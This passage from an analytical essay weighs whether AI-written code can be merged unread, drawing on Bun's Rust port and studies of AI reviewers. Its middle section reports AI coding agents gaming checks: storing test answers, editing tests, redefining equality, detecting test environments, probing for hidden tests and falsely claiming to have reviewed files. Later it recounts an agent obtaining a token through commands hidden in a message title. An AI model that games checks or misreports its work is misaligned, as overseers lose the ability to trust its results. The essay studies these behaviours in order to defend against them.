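The first months went well for users. On 17 June, Anthropic began shipping Claude Code on the Rust version, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code had switched by searching the copy on his own computer, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that no longer occur in the Rust version. In one of his tests, a program that builds the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had a test that exceeded 900 MB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version but stayed below about 120 MB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma also had a problem with database connections that froze after a pause, and the Rust version recovered from it.

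These results don't separate the effect of Rust from that of months of AI-assisted repair. Piirainen suggests that the team could have put the same effort into better Zig code. But Sumner had already written in July that an earlier attempt to fix one of the leaks in Zig was never merged, because it was harder to be confident in the fix without Rust's automatic clean-up.

Finding the remaining problems took much longer than the port. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week of the merge, though some may have been in the Zig version too. Claude then carried out 11 rounds of security review. The team also set up continuous fuzzing of the code that reads files. The fuzzing ran that code 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which people review.

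The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and more than six weeks after the date Sumner had first announced. The team added many features in the meantime, so the port cannot be blamed for the whole delay. Piirainen, writing just before the release, also pointed to more than 5,000 open pull requests. He quotes Sumner saying that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

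The announcement *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. It credits some of these fixes to a Claude session that continuously compares the new version's output with those of the last Zig release and Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 fixes. These totals include old bugs and routine maintenance as well as porting mistakes, so they don't measure the port's defect rate.

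Reports from ordinary users are more informative. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese log of moving a small server and a file-processing tool to the new version, describes four things that broke, including a function that Bun had removed and a settings file that the new version read more strictly. Each needed only a small correction, and at least some of the changes look deliberate. When Bun merged the port, devtake wrote that the next year of bug reports would be the real data. After a little over six months, these results are consistent with a successful but not flawless port.

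### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

Most AI-written code has no older program to compare it with, but the Bun port did. The Zig version served as the specification, so the Rust code was supposed to handle even strange inputs the same way. The team had also built up its test suite before the port began, so the tests could not copy the agents' mistakes.

Gergely gives three conditions for repeating the project: a highly motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Many teams that want to merge code without reading it have neither such an engineer nor such a test suite.

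Even a port needs some judgement about what the old program was meant to do. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of translating a C program that adds two numbers into Python, where integers have no maximum size. The translator has to know whether the programmer relied on what the C program did when the sum was too large or assumed that this would never happen, and the code alone doesn't show which. Bun's port raised a similar question about text stored in pairs of bytes. If the last byte had no partner, the Zig version ignored it and the Rust version crashed. The team decided that users should get the old behaviour and changed the Rust version to ignore the byte too.

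Bun's newer features show how much testing depends on having existing software to compare with. Version 1.4.3 added a TypeScript type checker that is a port of Microsoft's and passes all of Microsoft's conformance tests. The parts of Bun that imitate Node.js can use Node's own tests, and Jarred and colleagues added 1,517 of these in version 1.4. The same release introduced Bun.WebView, a tool for controlling a web browser from a program. No earlier version of Bun had it, so its outputs cannot be compared with those of the Zig release, and people have to decide what it should do before anyone can test it.

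The online shop is in the same position if it adds a discount for loyal customers. Someone has to decide whether a customer counts as loyal after five orders or after a year, whether returned orders count, and whether the discount applies to gift cards. If nobody answers these questions, the agent will choose, and the property-based tests it writes from those choices will pass.

Some new programs are still good candidates for use without a human reader. *Software 2.0* describes a program that works out the structure of commands typed into a computer, so that an AI assistant can decide which ones need approval. The developer has used it in production for months and rarely reads its code. But he says this is possible because of three properties that most projects lack, including a narrow and detailed task.

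### How many defects AI reviewers find

The Bun port relied on AI reviewers to do most of the reading. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, April 2026), a study of coding agents' GitHub pull requests in the AIDev collection, is much less encouraging about such reviewers. Maintainers merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

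The researchers conclude that review agents cannot effectively replace people, but merge rates are poor evidence for that. Maintainers usually comment on changes they care about, so a pull request with no human comments may be one nobody wanted. A good reviewer should also lower the merge rate if the code is bad.

Chowdhury and Ferdous also looked at 98 pull requests that maintainers closed without merging after only automated review. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security hole or a design fault. They identified these comments mainly by keywords. They didn't analyse comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so they can't show that useless comments led maintainers to abandon the changes. The tool that reviewed the most pull requests in this group was GitHub's security scanner, which is quite different from a language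 model told to look for faults in a change.

They also cite an earlier analysis that may matter more, in which developers acted on 60% of human review comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from automated reviewers, depending on the tool. If most comments aren't worth acting on, people stop reading them and miss the useful ones. Bun avoided this problem by having another agent deal with the comments.

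None of these figures measures the share of defects that a reviewer catches, which requires knowing where the defects are. Zietsman planted bugs to measure this, but used very few. A team could do it on a larger scale by borrowing from mutation testing. It would introduce small faults into working code, show each one to the AI reviewer as a normal pull request, and count how many the reviewer reports. It should also include some harmless changes, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every fault. Undoing old bug fixes would give more realistic faults than swapping symbols.

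### When writer and reviewer are the same model

In the Bun port, Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Chowdhury and Ferdous mention that automated reviewers often check code written by a model from the same company, and that this raises concern about shared biases, but they didn't measure the effect.

Using a separate instance of the model as the reviewer removes one source of shared error, because it can't be misled by reasoning it never sees. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote much weaker tests when they had just written faulty code in the same conversation. But both instances have the same training, so a new conversation won't correct a gap in the model's knowledge or a tendency to overlook something, such as the fact that Rust removes the contents of `debug_assert!` from release builds.

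A model from another company might help in that case, though probably less than one would hope. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, many of the agents' shared failures came from the specification they all worked from. Giving Zietsman's reviewer the bond-market convention it lacked would probably help more than switching models.

Shared blind spots also make agreement between reviewers misleading. Suppose two reviewers each find 30 real bugs, 20 of which are on both lists, for a total of 40 different bugs. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first one's 30, or two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all the bugs, there are 30 ÷ ⅔ = 45 in total, and only about 5 remain. But this estimate works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. If there are another 50 bugs that neither reviewer can recognise, both lists stay the same, and the team still concludes that only about 5 bugs remain.

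Bun's 19 regressions would be a good test for such blind spots, since two Claude reviewers had checked the code and the causes are now known. Someone could give the faulty versions to new instances of the same model, to models from other companies and to experienced Rust programmers, and compare which faults each group finds. The models would need to have been trained before July 2026, when Sumner published some of the answers.

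## Code written to pass its checks

Most of the regressions in the Bun port were accidents that the tests missed, but Claude also emptied some functions to make compiler errors disappear. This is gaming a check, which means producing code that passes a test or other check without doing what the check is meant to ensure. AI researchers usually call the wider behaviour reward hacking.

### Accidents and selected faults

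A test suite samples a program's behaviour. Suppose a programmer's misunderstanding makes a program give wrong answers on 30% of inputs. If the team tests it on ten typical inputs, the chance that it passes all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Passing all ten is therefore good evidence that a program's error rate is below 30%.

This reasoning assumes that the mistake is unrelated to the tests, which is no longer true once the writer sees the results and tries again. If an agent made 50 unrelated attempts, each wrong on 30% of inputs, the chance that at least one would pass ten random tests is 76%, and the team would see only the one that passed. Real attempts are related, because an agent learns from each failure, but some of what it learns may be about the tests instead of the task. An agent that can read the tests can write code specifically to pass them.

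Training can encourage models to write code that passes its checks without being correct. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that developers have to design these tasks carefully, or models learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If the reward is for passing tests, a solution that games the tests earns as much as a correct one. Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to catch, because the saboteur would look for faults that every check misses.

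### A function with ten stored answers

Suppose the online shop has ten tests for its discount rule, including one at exactly €100, and an agent that can read them writes this:

```
answers = {20: 20, 50: 50, 99: 99, 100: 90, 101: 90.9,
           150: 135, 200: 180, 250: 225, 500: 450, 1000: 900}

def price(total):
    return answers.get(total, 0)
```

The function looks up the total in the list, so it passes all ten tests, but it returns a total of 0 for any basket that isn't listed.

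Measures of test quality don't help much. The tests run every line of the function, and mutation testing gives them a nearly perfect score because changing any of the 20 numbers in the list makes a test fail. Only a change to the final 0 goes unnoticed. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes the same behaviour in coding agents, which open the file of test cases, find the expected outputs, and return those instead of computing them. In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended towards such solutions, in a passage quoted by Taucher (2025).

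One new input is enough to expose the function. There are 99,901 possible totals between €1 and €1,000 in whole cents, so a random one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list. The team needs the right price for the new total, which can come from a person, an older program or a property such as "the customer pays 90% of any total of €100 or more". Even if the agent sees the property, it has no answers to store if nobody has chosen the inputs yet.

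Faults are harder to find in a function that is mostly right. Suppose the shop's delivery charges are wrong for Norway, and the only Norwegian test is a parcel of 2.4 kg. The agent makes the test pass by adding a line that returns the expected charge for exactly that parcel. Random orders rarely go to Norway, so they may not reveal the fault for a long time. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends changing the special-cased input slightly. Here, testing a 2.5 kg parcel to Norway would reveal the fault immediately.

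Testing with new inputs can still fail to expose a faulty program if the program detects that it is being tested. *TestJack* lists code that looks for a variable set by the testing tool, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also includes code that checks which function called it. Such a program could pass every test and behave differently for customers, so a team has to search the code for these tricks or compare the program's test results with its results in real use.

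### When the tests contradict the task

A researcher who sees an agent pass a test usually can't easily tell whether it did so honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using tests that an agent could pass only by cheating. It took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to open-source projects, and 103 short programming problems, and used an AI model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the task. One version of the tests had a single wrong expected result, and the other required two different results for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty.

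OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. The second figure is stronger evidence of cheating, because an agent that sees a single odd test might reasonably suspect that the task description is wrong. On the short problems with one wrong result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. These rates apply only to tasks that cannot be passed honestly. Most everyday tasks have an honest solution, so agents should game a much smaller share of ordinary work.

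Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four methods. The last column gives a remedy for each:

| Method | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition | Run the tests from a protected copy |
| Redefining "equal" | GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any text | Compare plain output outside the program |
| Counting calls | Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a different answer on the second call | Restart the program for each test |
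| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 looked for a name used in the test | Use inputs the writer hasn't seen |

Zhong and colleagues tried only the first and last remedies. Making the tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents feedback and several submissions raised both rates: the average pass rate on the solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%.

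The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often some models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strict ones. But simply asking a model not to cheat may do nothing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints results from a 2025 METR test in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The models and tasks differed between the two tests, but the strict instructions also told the agent what to do about a faulty test. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a contradictory SWE-bench task by asking for a human, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Teams should probably still give agents a way to report an impossible task, since doing so takes little effort.

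### How the rates have changed

In several comparisons, newer Claude models game their checks less often than older ones. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers behaviour during training. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) has the newest figures, from tasks that offered models a tempting shortcut.

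| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed impossible coding tasks | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| The same, with an instruction against it | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |
| False reports of its own work in training | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Rewarded cheating in coding training | 0.12–0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
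| Took the shortcut on one tempting task | 57% (Fable 5.1) | 34% (Fable 5.2) |

Each row compares models on similar tasks, but the rows can't be compared with one another. The 0.06% is low partly because it counts only episodes in which the model sought answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials and earned a reward for it. It excludes functions that store answers from visible tests. Attempts were far more common, and Anthropic's classifier flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the coding and other tasks that recent models shared. Some of those attempts may have been harmless, since Anthropic notes that whether such behaviour is bad often depends on the context. Still, the low rate of rewarded cheating is partly due to barriers that stopped the attempts.

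Across all the tempting tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On the task in the table, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests that a model recognises as tests will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

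The improvement isn't general either. According to Rogero, METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor, which also trains coding models, found a larger gap between standard and strict testing for newer models, though the increase was smaller for GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under the standard set-up and 82.0% under the strict one. Much of the cheating in Cursor's tests was looking up known fixes, which usually work, so it misleads teams that choose an agent by its score more than it harms users of the code.

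Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. That is far below the rates on impossible tasks, but a team merging thousands of changes a month would see such cases regularly.

### Which checks are hard to game

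A type checker would accept the function with ten stored answers, since it takes a number and returns a number, but a sound proof checker would reject any proof that the function gives the right price for every total.

But an agent that is allowed to edit the specification can make the proof succeed by adding a precondition that the total is one of the ten on the list. The person who owns the specification therefore has to approve every change to it, including changes to preconditions that look like technical details.

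In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems that were easy to game, and found an AI judge highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Held-out tests, which the agents could not see, improved detection only slightly. These tests are still useful to a team deciding whether to merge, because a failure is a reason to reject the code whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

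AI reviewers miss much more cheating in larger programs. The reviewers Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent had to make Django, a tool for building websites, use the new names for two database settings. The altered test passed only if the old name took precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name precedence and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would keep working. Claude Opus 4, acting as reviewer, accepted this, although it contradicted the task. Sumner kept the writer's reasoning from Bun's reviewers, which removes some of this influence, but the writer can still make the same argument in code comments.

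An AI reviewer may also claim to have read code that it never opened. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. A team can catch the simplest false claims by comparing the agent's report with the log of files it opened, which needs no judgement about the code.

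A human who reads the shop's function will see in seconds that it contains a list of answers and doesn't calculate a discount. People can notice without a test that code does nothing useful, but a plausible explanation can mislead them. When a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice first suspected the grader because the model's explanations were convincing, but the numbers in them didn't match those in the code. People also have to read the code to catch such problems. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

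### What the writer must not control

An agent should run most checks itself while it works, because the feedback helps it write better code. The decision to merge needs a second run that the agent can't influence, which requires protecting more than the main test files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes agents changing stored sample outputs and marking tests to be skipped. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, also checks for changes to the settings that select which tests run. It counts weakening a test as real gaming unless the evaluator's own copy will replace that file, which makes the change ineffective.

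The agent that writes the code should not be able to change the copy of anything used to check it: the tests, their expected results, the settings that run them, the compiler's options, the specification and the AI reviewer's instructions. Agents often have good reasons to propose changes to these, since tests go out of date and some are wrong. A person can review such changes in a separate pull request, which is far less work than reading all the code.

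The team should also hide some of the test inputs from the agent until the code is finished. Showing the agent a few examples avoids most of the loss that Zhong and colleagues saw when they hid every test. The team should limit what the agent learns from each failure, because an agent that gets a detailed report and unlimited attempts can gradually fit its code to the hidden tests too. The team also has to run the submitted program where the program can't read the hidden tests. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite.

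These barriers can fail when the agent improves. Anthropic found that about half of the environments it used to train models to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It had tested them beforehand, but had tested some only with older models that were not capable enough to find the loopholes. A team that moves to a stronger coding agent should have that agent try to get around the barriers before relying on them again.

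## The argument for accepting code unread, premise by premise

A team that keeps its checks out of the agent's reach can put some trust in a pass. It still has to decide whether a pass is enough to merge code that nobody has read. The argument that it is enough has three premises:

1. Automatic checks leave few enough defects.
2. The failures that remain are limited in size, and the team can undo them.
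3. Human review supplied nothing else that the team will miss.

If all of these premises are true of a piece of code, reading it wastes an engineer's time. But they may be true of only some of a company's programs, so the argument isn't enough to decide what to do with AI-written code in general.

### Three programmers who changed their minds

In July 2026, Martin relied on tests and quality measures instead of reading his agents' code, but he did read some things. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that in August he had agents audit their finished work and advised people to read the audits very carefully, especially the parts about what the agent had not done. He estimated that agents made him about five times as productive, even after counting the time he spent on all these checks.

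In September he gave up the case for strict checks. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him saying that the agents improved so much while he was building his harness (the system of checks and instructions around them) that he no longer needed it. He did not say that he had gone back to reading code. His argument is weaker without the checks, because they were his evidence that the unread code was good. He still has his experience with the agents, but Fowler finds his posts frustratingly short on detail.

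Seemann used to doubt that agents could usefully check one another's work. He now sees no inherent barrier to producing software without anyone reading the code, though he doesn't claim that anyone has done this yet. He compares the question to self-driving cars, which have to be better than human drivers but not perfect. That standard is fair but hard to apply to code. Researchers can count crashes per mile for both human drivers and self-driving cars, but the field studies of coding agents compare changes written by agents with changes written by people. They don't compare changes accepted unread with changes that someone has read.

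Osmani's view changed the most within one year. In January, he expected teams to keep a human sign-off, and for code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, he also wanted a person to work out how an attacker could abuse the change (Osmani, 2026, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*). By August, he was choosing places where automatic checks could replace his own reading (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Quality*). In September, he wrote that people don't need to read every line, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it (Osmani, 2026, *The Code Nobody Reads*). He thinks the pace of change in each industry will depend on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo the failures that the checks miss. He acknowledges that he helps build a tool that writes code.

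### What an AI reviewer adds, and what it leaves

Osmani also reports figures from Anthropic that bear on the first premise. An AI reviewer there examines nearly every pull request, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Looking back at past incidents on its website claude.ai, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release if it had checked every change.

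According to Osmani, most of those bugs had got past careful people. An AI reviewer that catches a third of them is therefore a valuable addition to human review, but the other two thirds would still have reached users. A team that wants to drop human review also needs to know how many defects a person would catch that the AI would miss. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure this, because bugs that human reviewers caught never caused incidents and so weren't in the sample.

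### The comparison with compilers

The most popular defence of accepting code unread compares AI to compilers, a comparison Kleppmann used for proved code. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin making the comparison and reports that in the late 1970s he worked with a faulty compiler, checked its output line by line, and had to write a program to correct it. Compilers improved, programmers learned to trust them, and he thinks the same is happening with AI.

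He is right that compilers did not have to be perfect before people trusted them. Yang and colleagues found bugs in every compiler they tested, and people had been relying on most of those compilers for years. If agents had a similar record, it would be odd to insist on reading their code.

Trail of Bits, a security company, replies that compilers have two properties that language models lack. First, a compiler is deterministic, so it gives the same output for the same input, while a model may write different code each time it receives the same request. Second, a compiler preserves meaning. If a Python program contains `result = x + y`, running it should add x and y, and a system that does something else demonstrably has a bug. A request to "fix the authentication bug" doesn't define what would count as fixed, so nobody can check whether the agent translated it faithfully until somebody decides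 what it meant.

The loss of meaning is the more serious problem. If a team has thoroughly checked today's code, it hardly matters that the agent would write something different tomorrow. Determinism does help people build trust, though. Millions of programmers use the same compiler, and when one of them finds a wrong translation, the fix protects everyone. An agent's mistake in the online shop's discount rule may exist in no other program, in which case only the shop's customers can run into it.

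Even compilers can be trusted only for what the source code can express, and a request in English leaves far more unstated than a program does. Trail of Bits gives the example of encryption code, which must take the same time for every input because an attacker who measures small timing differences may be able to work out the secret key. Most languages have no way to state this requirement, and until recently, programmers who needed it had to write the machine-level instructions by hand.

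The comparison also fails because a team that uses agents usually keeps the generated code and discards the conversation that produced it. A programmer who finds a fault in a compiled program corrects the source code, compiles it again, and can throw the old machine code away. A later issue of *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes the programmer Sam Ruby asking what people will "keep, edit and trust as the source of truth". Ruby compiled a web application of about 60,000 tokens into 4 million tokens of C. People can leave the C unread because the original source specifies everything that the program does.

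Some developers are trying to build such an upper layer for agents. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) describes keeping an up-to-date specification, from which his agent derives plain-language test cases before it writes any code. The agent then turns these into a script that queries the finished application without using AI, so a model can't make up the result. This arrangement is sensible and makes the specification more like source code. But as with the sorting program, the agent still decides whatever the specification leaves open.

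The comparison works best for ports like Bun's. intertwingly's *Partly in the Right* (2026) describes an AI-assisted rewrite at the software company 37signals that replaced part of a screensaver with 47,674 lines of assembly language. A script compared the new version's output and error messages with the old version's for all 37 visual effects. Hardly anyone would want to read that much assembly, and a faulty screensaver does very little harm.

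### When a review pays for itself

The harm matters because a team can afford to miss a defect that costs little. Whether a human review is worth its cost depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that a change still contains a serious defect after the automatic checks.
- **c** is the share of those defects that the reviewer would catch.
- **L** is the average loss when one of them reaches users.
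- **r** is the cost of the review, including any delay.

A review prevents a loss of L with probability p × c, so it pays for itself when

p × c × L > r.

Suppose p is 0.05, c is 0.4 and r is $100. The reviewer catches a serious defect in 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of changes, or one in 50. Fifty reviews cost $5,000, so they are worth doing if an escaped defect costs more than $5,000 on average. If the reviewer is tired and c falls to 0.05, only one review in 400 catches a serious defect, and the break-even cost of an escaped defect rises to $40,000.

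The value of c should be the catch rate for defects that the other checks have missed, which was only a third in the earlier example with easy and hard defects. Adding a good AI reviewer lowers p, but it may also lower c if it removes the defects that people would have found and leaves the ones they overlook.

Here is the rule applied to three cases, again with invented numbers:

| | Throwaway script | Payment system | AI training code |
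|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a surviving defect (p) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Share that review catches (c) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Loss per defect (L) | $100 | $40,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Average loss prevented (p × c × L) | $8 | $320 | $2,000 |
| Cost of review (r) | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

The script counts last month's orders for a meeting. It is the most likely of the three to be wrong, but a mistake wastes an hour of someone's work. Osmani accepts unread code in cases like this, where the program has no users or nobody will keep it. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) is much more critical of unread code, but it also makes exceptions for proofs of concept and software people write for themselves. But a short-lived script can still be dangerous. If this one had permission to delete customer records, L would depend on what it might delete.

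In the payment system, a defect charges 2,000 customers twice, and each double charge costs $20 to correct. A careful review costs $100 and prevents an average loss of $320. A hurried review, with c at 0.05, prevents an average loss of only $40, so if it also costs $100, the team would do better to skip it. A company that requires approval but leaves no time for reading may be paying more for the review than it saves.

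A spoiled training run can waste millions of dollars of computing time, so reviewing training code is worthwhile in this example even though the reviewer rarely finds anything. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in this code can become part of the trained model. The developers may not notice the flaw, and if they do, they have to retrain the model to remove it.

A team that can't read everything can use the same calculation to choose what to read. It should start with the changes where review prevents the most loss per dollar spent on it, which will often be a few lines of payment code rather than the largest pull request.

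### Making failures smaller

Reducing L often costs less than reviewing code. Suppose the shop releases its payment change to 1% of customers for a day. If somebody notices the double charges that day, the defect affects 20 people instead of 2,000 and costs $400 instead of $40,000. The careful review would then prevent an average loss of only $3.20, and the team could reasonably skip it. The shop could also limit losses by blocking any order with a discount above a fixed amount, or by giving a new program read-only access to the database.

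This is the best argument for accepting code unread, because it doesn't require anyone to believe the code is good. But it works only for failures that people can notice quickly and reverse. The team can remove a faulty change in minutes, but that doesn't recover stolen money or make leaked data secret again.

Goldsmith describes a near miss at the data company Snowflake. In June 2026, a change to one of its public projects removed a step that cleaned strangers' text before a script used it. Five days later, an AI agent that the security company Wiz uses to look for weaknesses posted a message with commands hidden in its title and obtained an access token, which let it read internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake repaired the script and replaced the token the same day, and found no other intruder in its logs. If a criminal had found the flaw first, the quick repair would not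 have undone the theft.

GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix co-authored the change, but Wiz could not determine whether it introduced the flaw or only failed to catch it. Goldsmith assumes a person had approved the change, so the case is as much a warning about weak review as about no review. He would leave work unread only if someone can reverse it or it must pass a check that can block it. The check must also give the same answer every time and ignore any explanation that comes with the change. That excludes AI reviewers, which a confident explanation can mislead. He would still have a person read every change to the files that control how a project builds and releases its software, since a fault there can disable the other checks. Goldsmith's company sells AI automation, but this exception is sound advice for any team.

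### Rare, very large losses

The break-even rule needs an average loss, and a team can badly misjudge that average from its own records. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 escaped defects cost $1,000 each, and the other one costs $50 million. The average is

0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $50,000,000 ≈ $51,000.

That is ten times the break-even loss of $5,000, so the team should review its code. But a team that has recorded 200 escaped defects has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never having seen the expensive kind. A team that hasn't seen one would use its years of data to estimate L at $1,000 and wrongly conclude that review was a waste of money.

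More data wouldn't help much, since the figure that matters comes from an event that hasn't happened yet. An average is also the wrong guide if the loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone, because no number of correctly handled routine cases compensates for such a loss. Seemann distinguishes errors that people can correct, such as a wrongly applied discount, from errors like those of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients lethal overdoses.

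For AI training code, the worst case may be a model that behaves dangerously in ways its developers don't detect. Nobody has the records needed to estimate the frequency or size of losses from such a model, so the $2 million in the table covers only losses that can be measured. If those alone are high enough, the rule can show that review is worth its cost, but it can't show that skipping review is safe when the unmeasured losses might be enormous. In that case the team needs stronger evidence about the code itself, such as a proof of the property that matters or a slow review by several people.

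### What a team stops understanding

The third premise has the least support. The Microsoft studies found that, besides finding defects, reviewers share knowledge and suggest better designs, and someone who has read a change can help when it fails.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, posted on 3 July 2026 that he reads the code. Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute that followed, contrasts his practice with Martin's and quotes the engineer Cindy Sridharan. She argues that people who don't know how their code works can't debug it and so don't really own it, and that customers who need reliability shouldn't trust such a supplier. An agent can often do the debugging, but the team has a problem if the agent fails or confidently repairs the wrong thing and nobody on the team can tell.

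Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI use affects understanding in a randomised experiment with 52 software developers. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, the developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with access to AI, and then all took a test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower, about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010), and had not finished the task significantly faster. The lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI.

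This was a small experiment on learning something new, so its results may not apply to an experienced engineer directing agents in a familiar program. It also didn't test whether reading the AI's code would have restored the lost understanding. But the weakened skills included reading code and debugging, which a team needs when an unread program breaks. A team that stops reading code may also get worse at it. Its reviewers would then catch fewer defects, and the break-even rule would seem to justify even less review.

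People can also lose the reasons behind the code. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, calls a team's lost understanding of its program cognitive debt. She distinguishes this from intent debt, which builds up when nobody has recorded the goals and limits the program should respect.

Trail of Bits gives an example from its own tool Vendetect, which looks for code copied from one project to another. A user whose copy crashed asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced results. Vendetect's developer knew that the way the input was organised prevented this function from calling itself more than a few times. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the user's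 Mac treated as the same file.

Vendetect's unit tests failed on the new version, so an automatic check would have blocked this change. But the tests would not have shown why the original function was safe, and the next agent might have tried to change it again. A one-line comment giving the reason could have prevented that. Written records such as Bouchery's specification can therefore supply part of what people learn from reading code, provided someone keeps them accurate.

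They are less help with the overall design. intertwingly quotes David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals on how designers used AI to build the final features of Basecamp 5. Each pull request seemed reasonable, but 20 or 30 of them together left the program's structure "a little like a Swiss cheese". Reverting one change would not have repaired it, and a reviewer who read the changes one at a time might have approved them all. Hansson believes a newer model would have managed the job, and he may be right.

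Nedelcu (2026) explains in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* that automatic checks are weak here because there is no good measure of whether code will be easy to change, and the effects of a bad design take months or years to appear. Code that only agents change must still suit agents, though perhaps not human readers. He and colleagues found that projects whose code had become more complex added less code in later months, even with AI.

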